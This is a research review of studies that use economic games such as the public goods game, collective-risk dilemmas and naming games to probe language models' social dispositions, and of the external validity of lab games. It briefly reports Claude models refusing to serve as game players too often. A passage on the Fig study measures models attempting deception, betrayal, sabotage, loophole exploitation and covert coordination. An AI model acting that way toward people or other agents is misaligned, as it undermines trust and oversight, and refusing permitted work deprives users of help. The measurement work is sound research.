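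Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in the last round like this. This is the best evidence of recall in the SILICA results, because neither a selfish nor a fair player would make this move, and a model that had misread the payoffs would have no reason to wait until round ten.

The nine rounds of cooperation are harder to interpret. They look like a correct response to the new payoffs, but Qwen3-32B also cooperated 95% of the time in the standard version, where defecting earns more in any single round, so it may have played both versions the same way. At that rate, it could have defected in up to half of the final rounds of the standard version if it cooperated in all the others. The new payoffs may therefore have discouraged last-round defection without eliminating it, or may have made no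 difference.

### A control that overturned the first explanation

In the naming game, six models agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which Bin Tareaf's test could detect agreement. In the five models for which he kept full records, all of the first twenty pairs matched on the first name in the list. Pairs picking at random from the ten names would match one time in ten. He first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention they already knew rather than negotiating one, much as Barrie and Törnberg argue.

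When he read the transcripts, he noticed that his program showed every agent the ten names in the same order and recorded the first name on the list whenever it couldn't interpret a reply. Agents could therefore agree immediately by picking the first name, without knowing anything about the naming game.

Once each agent had its own order, the five fast models needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2 needed 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill was no slower, but it settled on E instead of A.

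The agents were negotiating after all, but a shared preference for one name, which shuffling the lists had not removed, made it easy. Even the slowest needed only about half of the roughly 2,000 interactions taken by simple programs that follow the classic naming-game rules. Bin Tareaf now describes the original conclusion as a confident and wrong claim about the mechanism, and says the control that exposed the error took only a few hours of computing.

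He grades only this finding above the lowest of three levels of confidence, partly because it held in a version that rewarded mismatches. That result makes the pattern robust, but it seems to count against reading the pattern as a disposition, because it makes the matching look more like a habit. Agents that still match when matching loses them points aren't responding to the payoffs. They would have earned more by picking names at random, since nine pairs in ten would then have differed.

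Bin Tareaf deposited a plan online about three hours before his first run, but he designed the ultimatum game's fixed offers and the naming game's shuffled lists later, after seeing problems in the data. He is the sole author, and no independent analyst checked his code against the records, though he has published both. R1-Distill completed only part of the runs, so the apparent benefit of reasoning training rests on one incomplete set of results from one small model. None of the twelve models is close to the systems that large companies deploy.

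### Contributing when there is no risk

Larger commercial models show a similar lack of response to payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested one model from each of five developers in a *collective-risk dilemma*, a game invented to study group decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose what they have left with probability *p*.

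The fair share is 2 units per round, and if everyone contributes it, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 50%, so a group maximising its average earnings should contribute nothing when *p* is lower and the fair share when *p* is higher. In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

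When the risk of disaster is zero, a player who contributes to the pool loses what she puts in and benefits no one else, so neither selfishness nor generosity nor fear of disaster gives her a reason to contribute. Six copies of each model played ten games at this setting. The table gives each player's average total out of 40, first with the original prompt and then with an added statement that only the player's own final cash payoff matters.

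| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much when there was no risk as at any other risk level, and three of those four contributed roughly the fair share. A model repeating the human results would have contributed less at low risk. These models seem instead to have adopted a strategy of splitting the target equally or, in Grok's case, giving away nearly everything.

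The wording of the original prompt encourages this. It uses the name "climate account" for the pool, includes the statement that the group "must" reach the target, and has two hints at an equal split, but it does not specify the player's goal. A model could reasonably treat the target as its assignment. Huynh and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing the normative words and the name of the game, and the same four models still contributed at zero risk. Adding the sentence about the player's own payoff had a larger effect, with Claude and Gemini then contributing almost nothing at zero risk. They could evidently work out that contributing was pointless, but did not act on it until the prompt included a goal.

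Their contributions at 10% risk are harder to judge. Contributing nothing earns 36 units on average and contributing the fair share earns 20, so a player who cares about average earnings keeps her money. But a player who badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing might still pay 20 to remove the risk. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the fair share at high risk.

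In separate calls that didn't affect the game, the researchers asked whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target earned more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet contributed nearly the same amounts at low and high risk. A model can therefore calculate the better option when asked and still not choose it in play. Researchers who use games to measure a model's dispositions therefore need more than a comprehension check, which doesn't show whether the model used its understanding when it moved.

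The models responded to other players, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most. In 1,000 games, each with one model and five scripted partners, the model made the best possible sequence of moves in 186. In all 186, the best sequence was to contribute the fair share, which the model tended to do anyway. Some models kept contributing when the outcome could no longer change. Beside partners who always gave 4, Grok contributed another 16 units on average after the pool had reached its target. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these unnecessary contributions.

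Qwen3-235B made a last-round mistake similar to the one its smaller relative made in SILICA. It contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then usually nothing, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. If its five partners have all contributed their fair share and the risk is 90%, contributing the last 2 units lets it keep 20 for certain, while withholding them gives it a 10% chance of keeping 22, or 2.2 on average. Contributing nothing in the last round is the standard advice for a repeated public goods game without a target, but here it reduces the player's expected payoff by almost 90%.

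Qwen3-235B stopped contributing just as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, and it stopped even when its scripted partners kept contributing. Its choice depended on the round number, not on how much was in the pool. But when the researchers deleted the hints about an equal split from the prompt, the same model contributed about 35 units per player, and its groups reached the target, contributing far more than they needed to.

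## Games written to be absent from the training text

Changing a game's payoffs can make the memorized move wrong, but the game still resembles the original, and a model may start from the original's answer. Barrie and Törnberg propose inventing games instead. A *new game* is written so that neither it nor its results are likely to be in the training text, which leaves a model no published move to copy.

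To make games that are absent from the training text, researchers have drawn payoffs from a wide range, combined rules, and had a language model write the games. Most of this work tests whether a model can predict what people would do in a game that nobody has played. These tests measure how well the model simulates people, but they don't show how it acts for itself, because a model can predict a choice without being disposed to make it.

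### New numbers in an old game

The simplest method is to keep a classic game and change its numbers. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the parameters of eight classic games adjustable, because models had probably seen the fixed versions in training. Ten copies of a model played each game, and the researchers scored how close they came to the game-theoretic solution. GPT-3.5's scores were fairly consistent when the researchers repeated or reworded a game, but less so when they changed its settings. The scores measure skill at solving games, so copies lost points for cooperating in the public goods game.

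Changing the numbers in a game often leaves the answer unchanged. In a beauty contest where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, the best guess is about 33 if everyone expects an average of 50, but 22 if everyone reasons that way, and so on down to zero. The same reasoning leads to zero if the fraction is a half or three-quarters. In the public goods game, contributing nothing is the selfish choice for any multiplier larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players. A model that has memorized "choose zero" will therefore be right in thousands of unpublished settings.

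The same holds for games with two players and two moves. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating against a defector. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0. Defecting earns more against a cooperator if T is larger than R, and more against a defector if P is larger than S. These two comparisons determine a selfish player's best replies, so apart from ties there are only four kinds of game, whatever payoffs a researcher chooses.

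*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) builds its new games from a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single-round games for lottery tickets. R was always 10 and P always 5, while S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which gave 121 games. The researchers widened both ranges to 0–20, which added 320 games. The table sorts the new games by their best replies.

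| | T below 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 5** | Cooperating always earns more (harmony game): 125 | The better move is the opposite of the other player's (snowdrift game, or Chicken): 125 |
| **S below 5** | The better move is the same as the other player's (stag hunt): 25 | Defecting always earns more (prisoner's dilemma): 25 |

The other 20 lie on the borders, where S is 5 or T is 10. The researchers consider these 320 games novel because people had never played them in an experiment, but the textbook analysis of the four kinds covers all of them.

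### A close fit to people, and how it came about

Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) 20 times on each game. They called the moves A and B because words such as "cooperate" and "opponent" had led models in early trials to answer from memorised scenarios. The table compares cooperation rates over the 121 original games. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates being compared rose and fell together perfectly across the games.

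| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama matched people's behavior better than the equilibrium prediction did, but its cooperation rate in a given game typically differed from the human rate by about 18 percentage points.

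The researchers got the fit after several changes to their method. When they asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its cooperation looked almost random. They then had Llama write a long answer, from which Qwen extracted the choice, and added instructions that led Llama through a comparison of the outcomes. Finally, they had Qwen throw out answers with faulty logic, and Llama played those games again.

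They chose the wording of these instructions, and of Qwen's, that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T. In the original 121 games, cooperating in that region never earns a player less than defecting, so this is a fair check of whether a model has understood the payoffs. But people's cooperation is also most pronounced there, so the procedure selected for part of the models' match with people. It did not select for Llama's lower cooperation when T is larger than R.

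In the new games, Llama kept cooperating wherever S was at least as large as T, even when this was no longer the best reply. For example, when R is 10, S is 18 and T is 15, a player facing a cooperator earns 15 by defecting and only 10 by cooperating. R and P had no apparent effect on Llama's cooperation where S was at least as large as T. About 30% of the festival visitors followed a similar rule, cooperating only if this could not leave them behind the other player. Llama did so although its prompt stated that a player's prize depended only on her own points. When S and T were both below 5, its choices looked random.

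Equilibrium analysis predicts a different pattern, so an experiment with people could show which forecast is more accurate. Cera Palatsi and colleagues published a plan for one but had not run it, so their predictions for the 320 games are untested.

They give two reasons to think Llama wasn't reciting its training text: no results existed for the new games, and three models trained on similar text behaved differently. The first reason rules out copying a result for a particular pair of payoffs, but a model can still apply a rule of thumb from familiar games to similar ones. The second is weak because different models may reproduce different parts of the literature. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may play the equilibrium because its training text contained more game theory.

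The fit may also be limited to single-round games. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, open-source models played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In one of the paper's two set-ups, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

### Combining rules

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) varied both the rules and the numbers of the 11–20 money-request game. They changed six features: the lowest and highest numbers a player may request, the points a player is sure to receive, the size of the bonus, the condition for earning it, and the gap between the two requests that some conditions use. The conditions include requesting exactly a set amount less than the other player, matching the other player's request, and the two requests adding up to an even number. Manning and Horton count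 883,320 distinct combinations, though the values they list multiply out to 883,200.

In one of the games, each player picks a number from 5 to 14 and receives that number minus two. Each gets 10 more points if the two numbers differ by exactly 6. A player who expects the other to pick 14 can also pick 14 and earn 12, or pick 8 and earn 16 with the bonus. A player who expects 8 should pick 14 and earn 22. So 14 and 8 are best replies to each other, and each player would rather be the one with 14. No textbook describes this game, but it resembles Chicken. Combining rules produces more variety than changing payoffs does, though players in every game in the set still pick a number and try to earn a bonus.

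Manning and Horton write that, to the best of their knowledge, almost none of these games is in the training text of GPT-4o, the model they used. The dates are better evidence, because Manning and Horton had fixed their prompts for GPT-4o months before the set of games existed. The games are now public, so they could be in the training text of later models. GPT-4o's training text may still include discussion of the original 11–20 game, whose analysis helps with many of the variants.

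Another answer to contamination is to draw games at random from a set defined in advance. The measured accuracy then holds for the whole set, even if a few of its games appeared in the training text. This works for forecasting, where it doesn't matter how the model produced a good forecast. It doesn't work for a researcher studying dispositions, who needs to know whether the model's answers were memorized.

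To build the forecaster, Manning and Horton first gave GPT-4o the original game 1,000 times with no extra instructions. It requested 19 in 87% of runs, whereas people's requests varied much more. They then wrote ten prompts, most of which told it that it was a human who thinks a certain number of steps ahead, and weighted them so that the mix of answers matched that of the 108 people in the 2012 experiment. Nearly half the weight went to a prompt describing someone who thinks one to three steps ahead.

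The mix also matched people's choices much more closely than plain GPT-4o did in the cycle and costless variants, which were not used to set the weights. For comparison, Manning and Horton made a set of agents that each request one fixed number. With the right weights, these agents reproduced the original results perfectly, but they failed on the variants because they could not change their requests as people did.

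### How well the prompts predicted people

For the main test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games and recruited 4,500 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played one game, so about three people played each game. Participants first answered a comprehension question. They received 50 cents and had a 1% chance of being paid their points in dollars. After exclusions, 4,249 answers to 1,490 games remained.

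The researchers compared how much probability each forecast gave to the numbers people picked. One rival forecast came from the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory in which some players choose at random and others respond to players who think fewer steps ahead.

| Rival forecast | Probability the prompted GPT-4o gave to people's choices, relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the prompts | 1.54 times |
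| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 times |

The prompted model beat all four rivals. Its advantage was smallest over the forecast in the last row, which treats every number as equally likely, so the other three did worse than that forecast. With ten numbers to choose from, an advantage of 1.22 times means the prompted model gave people's choices a probability of about 12%, instead of 10%.

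This measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The researchers mixed 20% random choice into every forecast so that no choice would be treated as impossible, except in the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. The prompted model looks better on a simpler measure. About 24% of people picked the number to which it gave the highest probability, while random picks would have matched that number about 9% of the time.

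A mistake in the sampling gave too much weight to conditions that don't use the gap, which make up about 30% of the set but supplied about 60% of the sample. Manning and Horton call the departure minor. It probably had little effect on their conclusion, since the prompted model's advantage was similar across most conditions.

The prompts told GPT-4o to be a human being "with all the cognitive biases", and Manning and Horton scored it on how well it imitated one, so none of this measures how GPT-4o would treat another player. Even without the prompts, the games mainly test how far ahead a player thinks. The researchers also report substantial gains from the same method in games about dividing money, but those are gains in predicting what people do.

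GPT-4o's answers without the prompts are closer to its own play. Manning and Horton also tested it without them on four new games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. In the 1–10 games, it mostly chose 9, one below the maximum, as it had chosen 19 in the original. It was therefore applying a rule to the numbers in each game, although it could have learned that rule from text about the original game.

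Llama's case is less clear-cut. Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave it no human character to play, so its choices were nominally its own, but they judged those choices as forecasts of human behaviour. They suggest that training made Llama an imitator of people, though its choices would match people's just as well if both followed the same rule of thumb. Qwen also discarded some of Llama's answers, so the results are poor evidence of what Llama is inclined to do without filtering.

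### Games written by a language model

Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, studied how models themselves act. Given a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, their system builds games in which that behaviour might benefit a player. It makes most of them by altering the rules, opponents or instructions of 135 existing text games. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the rest, which are for two to five players. It does not see the existing games and is told not to adapt a known one.

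That instruction is the only safeguard of the games' novelty. The researchers did not compare the games with training text or ask the models that played them which known game they resembled. A model draws on its training text when it writes games, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the players. In its game *Signal Loom*, players contribute to public contracts at a private cost, with the risk that nobody matches them, which sounds like the stag hunt with a new story. *Veiled Excavators* is less like the classic games. Rival players hold different clues to where a treasure is buried, and can publish them, trade them in private or pay for the missing one.

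Writing playable games also proved hard. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 60 games, of which 22 led to at least one working scenario, for a total of 27. The altered games supplied another 177 scenarios. Human reviewers judged the generated scenarios good tests of the intended behaviour in 54 of 60 ratings, but these ratings don't show whether the scenarios were new.

Five models played each of the 204 scenarios three times. Gu and colleagues told them to "play to win the game" and did not mention an evaluation. Claude models refused too often to be included as players, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was used as an opponent. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, read the records and judged whether the player had attempted the behaviour, alongside automatic checks of the game's state.

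| Behaviour | Scenarios (generated) | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 50 (6) | 79.6% |
| Deception | 31 (4) | 54.8% |
| Betrayal | 38 (5) | 49.7% |
| Sabotage | 33 (3) | 43.1% |
| Exploiting loopholes | 28 (4) | 30.3% |
| Covert coordination | 24 (5) | 13.3% |

The average over the six behaviours is 45.2%. It mostly reflects altered versions of existing games, because these make up 87% of the scenarios and Gu and colleagues report them together with the new games. A remembered strategy may not fit the altered games either, since they differ from the standard versions.

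Unlike the forecasts above, these are the models' own moves, but the models were told to win, and the games were designed to bring the behaviour out. A player who cooperates because it helps her win may give no weight to the other player's payoff. In the 60 altered scenarios that could also be run without the alteration, the attempt rate was 10.9 points higher with it. Telling the models to explore the game for anything that could help them win had a similar effect, raising the average attempt rate from 47.3% to 57.1% in the scenarios with complete results for both instructions. Cooperation was the only behaviour that became rarer, and it did so only slightly.

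Models can misread unfamiliar rules. In *Lantern Berths*, another generated game, one model mistook the number of players in a berth for a signal about payoffs. It concluded that an ally had betrayed it when a different player had entered the same berth, and its later attempts to recruit partners followed from that mistake. Models have seen the rules of the ultimatum game explained many times in training, but not the rules of a new game. A researcher who uses a new game to rule out recall therefore makes confusion a more likely explanation for a model's behavior.

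Gu and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour is predictable from a game's rules. They gave several predictors the rules, the behaviour's definition and the name of the model playing, and asked how likely the model was to attempt the behaviour in 16 test games the predictors had not seen. These games came from the altered games, not the newly written ones. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attempt, 0 for none). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

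The best predictor was the language model Kimi K3, given 16 worked examples. It scored 0.1965 (lower is better), against 0.2139 for predicting each behaviour's frequency in the other games. The 95% interval for its score, 0.1496 to 0.2458, includes 0.2139, so the improvement may be due to chance. Most of the gain came from cooperation (0.035 against 0.152) and deception. Kimi K3 did worse than the simple frequencies on betrayal, covert coordination and exploiting loopholes, and so, on average, did the predictors the researchers trained for the task.

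If models had strong dispositions that carried over from game to game, a good predictor given the model's name and the rules should have done better than this. However, sixteen games and an imperfect judge are not enough to conclude that models have no such dispositions.

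## How well games predict people's conduct outside the laboratory

Economists were arguing about whether these games predict people's conduct outside the laboratory before anyone tested a language model with them. Most human participants have not read the literature on the games, so contamination rarely explains a mismatch between their play and their behavior elsewhere.

### What separates a laboratory from a market

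Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, start from a simple formula. A person who takes an action *a* gets a satisfaction of

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and *M* is its moral cost or reward. Both depend on the stakes, *v*. *M* also depends on the strength of the social norm against the action, *n*, and on how closely other people watch, *s*. If a laboratory has more scrutiny and lower stakes than a market, a person with the same preferences in both will usually look more generous in the laboratory.

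The best evidence on the effects of scrutiny comes from an experiment with sports-card dealers that List published in 2006. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although no rule required it. List then sent buyers to dealers' stalls at a card show without telling the dealers they were in an experiment. There, price and quality were hardly related unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back.

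Anonymity is closely connected to scrutiny. In a 1994 experiment, 46% of dictators gave at least $3 of their $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who gave what. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other experiments cast doubt on this result.

Context includes what people bring to a game as well as its instructions. When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, play varied greatly. The Orma likened the public goods game to the *harambee*, a local collection for building a road or a school, and gave generously. People may also play a one-shot game as if they will meet the other player again, because most of their daily dealings are with people they will see again.

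The evidence on stakes is less consistent. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20%, but an experiment comparing $10 with $40 found no visible difference.

The direction of selection bias is also unclear. The card dealers who had declined to take part in the laboratory were less generous at the show than those who had accepted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy in the trust game than students. Students recruited as a whole class gave more in dictator games than volunteers did.

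Finally, laboratories restrict what people can do and for how long. People in the standard dictator game can't avoid being asked to give, and when one experiment let them pay to leave the game, many did. Sessions usually last about an hour, but behavior can change over a longer period. In a real job, workers in a "gift" condition worked considerably harder than others for the first few hours, and after that there was no difference.

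Laboratory games can also understate how well people behave elsewhere. People may behave better on television or in front of their children than in any laboratory, and they are kinder to family than to anonymous strangers. Levitt and List recommend using a model such as theirs to estimate the size and direction of the bias, then correcting for it. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), List defends the laboratory against economists who want to abandon it. He argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so a gap between their results need not mean that either is wrong.

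### Forty correlations

Much of this evidence compares averages. But a game could exaggerate everyone's generosity and still pick out the more generous people, which would be enough for many purposes. To test this, researchers have to observe the same people inside and outside the laboratory.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested how well games predict conduct outside the laboratory with 363 volunteers at the London School of Economics (LSE), mostly current and former students. Each volunteer came in on three days of the same week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's parcels. On the second, they played seven one-shot games for real money (two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game), which produced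 eight kinds of decision.

On the third day, the participants did an unrelated task, received £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant approached them with one of five requests.

| Request | Participants | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
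| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Of the 40 correlations between the eight decisions and the five requests, only one was statistically significant. Trustors who sent more money also gave more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54. About two of 40 correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the games predicted nothing, and according to LSE's summary of the published paper, none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The one significant result is also odd because dictator gifts, which seem closer to charity than trust does, had a correlation of −0.25 with donations to the same charity.

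The games predicted scores on the questionnaire slightly better. Dictator gifts and the amounts trustees returned each had a correlation of 0.20 with the total score, and public goods contributions had a correlation of 0.14. Decisions in the games were much more closely related to one another. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could compare 24 pairs of decisions, and 16 were significantly correlated. People were therefore fairly consistent from game to game, but this consistency did not extend to their behavior outside the laboratory.

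The study is stronger evidence against a close relationship than against a weak one. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, and some of the comparisons used only half the people who faced a request. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 reliably would take about 400 people. The request to carry boxes was also too easy to reveal differences between people, since only about six refused.

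Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) conducted a meta-analysis of studies that compared games with conduct in the field and found an average correlation of 0.14, which means that game play accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the correlations in those studies were significant. That is far more than chance would produce, but journals prefer positive results, which would inflate both the average correlation and the share that were significant.

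### Camerer's reply and the studies in which games did predict

In *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011), Colin Camerer answered Levitt and List by arguing that most experimental economists do not regard realism or external validity as especially important. An experiment can test a theory by creating the conditions the theory assumes, whether or not those conditions occur elsewhere, and Levitt and List accept this for tests of general theories. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez reply that few economists would be comfortable studying only how people play certain games. Camerer's argument does not help a researcher who wants to know how a language model will treat other agents outside the game.

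In his title, Camerer also describes laboratory results as successful in the field. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez call his paper a thorough review of the literature on external validity, while *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), an online commentary on the dispute, describes it as a set of arguments for laboratory experiments. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that economists could not draw strong conclusions until they had run more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings they care about.

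Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list 27 earlier studies, of which eight found that game play was related to field conduct, five found no relation, and 14 had mixed results. Among the studies that found a relation, contributions in a public goods game predicted the hole size of the traps and nets that 114 Brazilian fishermen used. In Ethiopia, groups of forest users with more conditional cooperators (people who contribute if others do) managed their forest better and spent more time monitoring it. In Peru, trustees who returned more money were more likely to repay their small loans, although the results for trustors were the opposite of what was expected.

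The fishing and forest studies used games that resembled the conduct they were meant to predict. A fisherman who uses a coarser net catches less himself and leaves more young fish for everyone, which is a public goods problem in real life. A net or a loan record also reflects many decisions over months, whereas the volunteers in London made one decision in a few seconds. But even a game that resembles the conduct can fail to predict it, as when a public goods game did not predict how 413 villagers in central India shared out salt. Selective reporting may also explain some of the successes, since most of the 27 studies compared a single game with one or a few field behaviours.

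Researchers do not agree on what should count as a match between a game and behavior outside the laboratory. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 mentioned settings to which the games should apply, ranging from household bargaining to taxation and military action. Researchers can say that a game was never meant to predict something it failed to predict, or find an analogy after it succeeds. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla describe the question of external validity as still largely unresolved.

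*Bridging the gap* directly tests the effect of matching. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had students play versions of the dictator game that were progressively closer to an ordinary charity collection. A few days later, each student walked through a university square where a woman with a bucket asked for a donation to a similar charity. The table shows how well each version predicted how much the students gave there.

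| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Earn €5, then share it with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Earn €4.90, then give coins to a collector at the door | 0.65 |

Roughly 100 people played each version. Having to earn the money made by far the largest difference, plausibly because people are freer with money that an experimenter has just handed them. The small gain from adding a collector may be due to chance. In the second version, participants who later gave nothing in the square had given the charity €1.96 on average.

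The researchers also emailed the students a link to volunteering opportunities, but the more realistic games predicted interest in volunteering no better than the standard game did. The version with the collector is so similar to the donation in the square that its high correlation mostly shows that people who give to a collector on one day tend to do so on another. Making a game more like one situation therefore improves its prediction for that situation, but doesn't show that the game measures generosity in general.

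### How noise hides a relationship

Low correlations can also come from poor measurement. Suppose that a person's score in a game is her stable tendency plus noise, such as her mood or a misread instruction, and that her conduct outside is likewise a tendency plus noise. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation between people that comes from the stable part. If the two sources of noise are unrelated, they do not affect how the scores vary together, but they make each score more spread out. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks:

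observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the conduct).

If the true correlation between behavior in a game and conduct outside the laboratory is 0.6, and each is measured with a reliability of 0.5, measurement error reduces the observed correlation to 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.3.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise, which recovers some of the lost correlation. The average of *k* measurements, each with reliability *r*, has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If each game score and each day of conduct has a reliability of 0.5, the average of seven scores has a reliability of about 0.88, and the average of 14 days has a reliability of about 0.93. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.54.

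Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their kind acts for 14 days by asking them to reconstruct each day. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions became much better as the researchers combined more rounds and more acts. Measurement error therefore explains part of the usual gap between laboratory and field. Because participants described their own days, some of the improvement could reflect a consistent self-image instead of consistent conduct.

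Measurement noise cannot explain every low correlation, and how much it explains depends on reliabilities that few studies measure. If the game and the outside behavior both have a reliability of 0.5, the meta-analysis's average correlation of 0.14 implies a true correlation of only 0.28. If the outside behavior is a single good deed with a reliability of 0.1, and the game's reliability is still 0.5, the same average implies about 0.63. Even then, the game is of little use for predicting one act, because with a true correlation of 0.6, a perfectly reliable game would have a correlation of only 0.19 with such a deed.

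### Levitt and List's factors for a language model

Applying these factors to language models is reasoning by analogy and not evidence, because Levitt and List drew their data from people.

For a language model, the counterpart of scrutiny is evaluation awareness. A person knows when she has left the laboratory, but a model can judge whether it is being tested only from the text in front of it. Anonymity has no clear equivalent. An experimenter can promise a person that nobody will link her to her choice, but a model has no good reason to believe such a promise, and the companies that run it can record what it does in ordinary use as well as in tests.

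Context matters at least as much for models as for people. The Orma understood the public goods game in terms of the *harambee*, and a model's responses draw on everything about public goods games in its training data. An experimenter can control the prompt but not that background.

Stakes change the most, because a model gains nothing from points. *W* in the formula is therefore zero and only *M* is left, unless an instruction to maximise points supplies a substitute for *W*. A model negotiating for a client has a similar instruction, and the client collects the gains. A game without a stated goal may therefore overstate how considerate the model will be at work, much as low-stakes games can with people. It could also understate this if the model takes more care when its choices affect real people.

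Models do not volunteer for experiments, so there is no self-selection in the usual sense. Researchers introduce a similar bias, however, because they often choose models that are cheap or small enough to run themselves, and they test them without the instructions and tools that a company adds to its product.

Restricted choices and short horizons limit what games can show about language models as much as they do for people. A model that must answer J or F cannot ask a question, propose a deal or decline to play, all of which an agent on a shared job might do. A one-shot game is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in a task that lasts for hours, in which early moves affect later ones.

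Reliability also works differently for models than for people. A reliable score has to average over many versions of a prompt, because repeating one version removes the randomness of single answers but not the effect of its wording and layout. Correlations also require many participants, and there are far fewer models than people. With the 25 models in Affonso's study, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Even that threshold assumes the models are independent, and several versions from one developer are not.

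## Whether preferences measured in one task predict choices in another

The volunteers in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's experiment behaved fairly consistently across games, but their play hardly predicted what they did outside the laboratory. Researchers can test a language model for the same consistency by estimating its preferences in one task and using them to predict its choices in another.

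*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared preference estimates from *elicitation tasks* with estimates from play in three social dilemmas. Elicitation tasks are simple choice tasks, such as dividing money, that each measure one preference in isolation.

### Fifteen tasks and three dilemmas

The study used three open-weight models of similar size: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Ten of its fifteen elicitation tasks came from published research on people, and the researchers designed the other five. In one task, the model picks one of nine ways to divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In another, it divides ten tokens between itself and an environmental organisation. The fifteen tasks involve 220 choices in total.

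In the dilemmas, the model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Both players receive 10 tokens each round and choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Dilemma | What the number means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Tokens given | Each token returns less than one to the giver, but more than one to the two players together |
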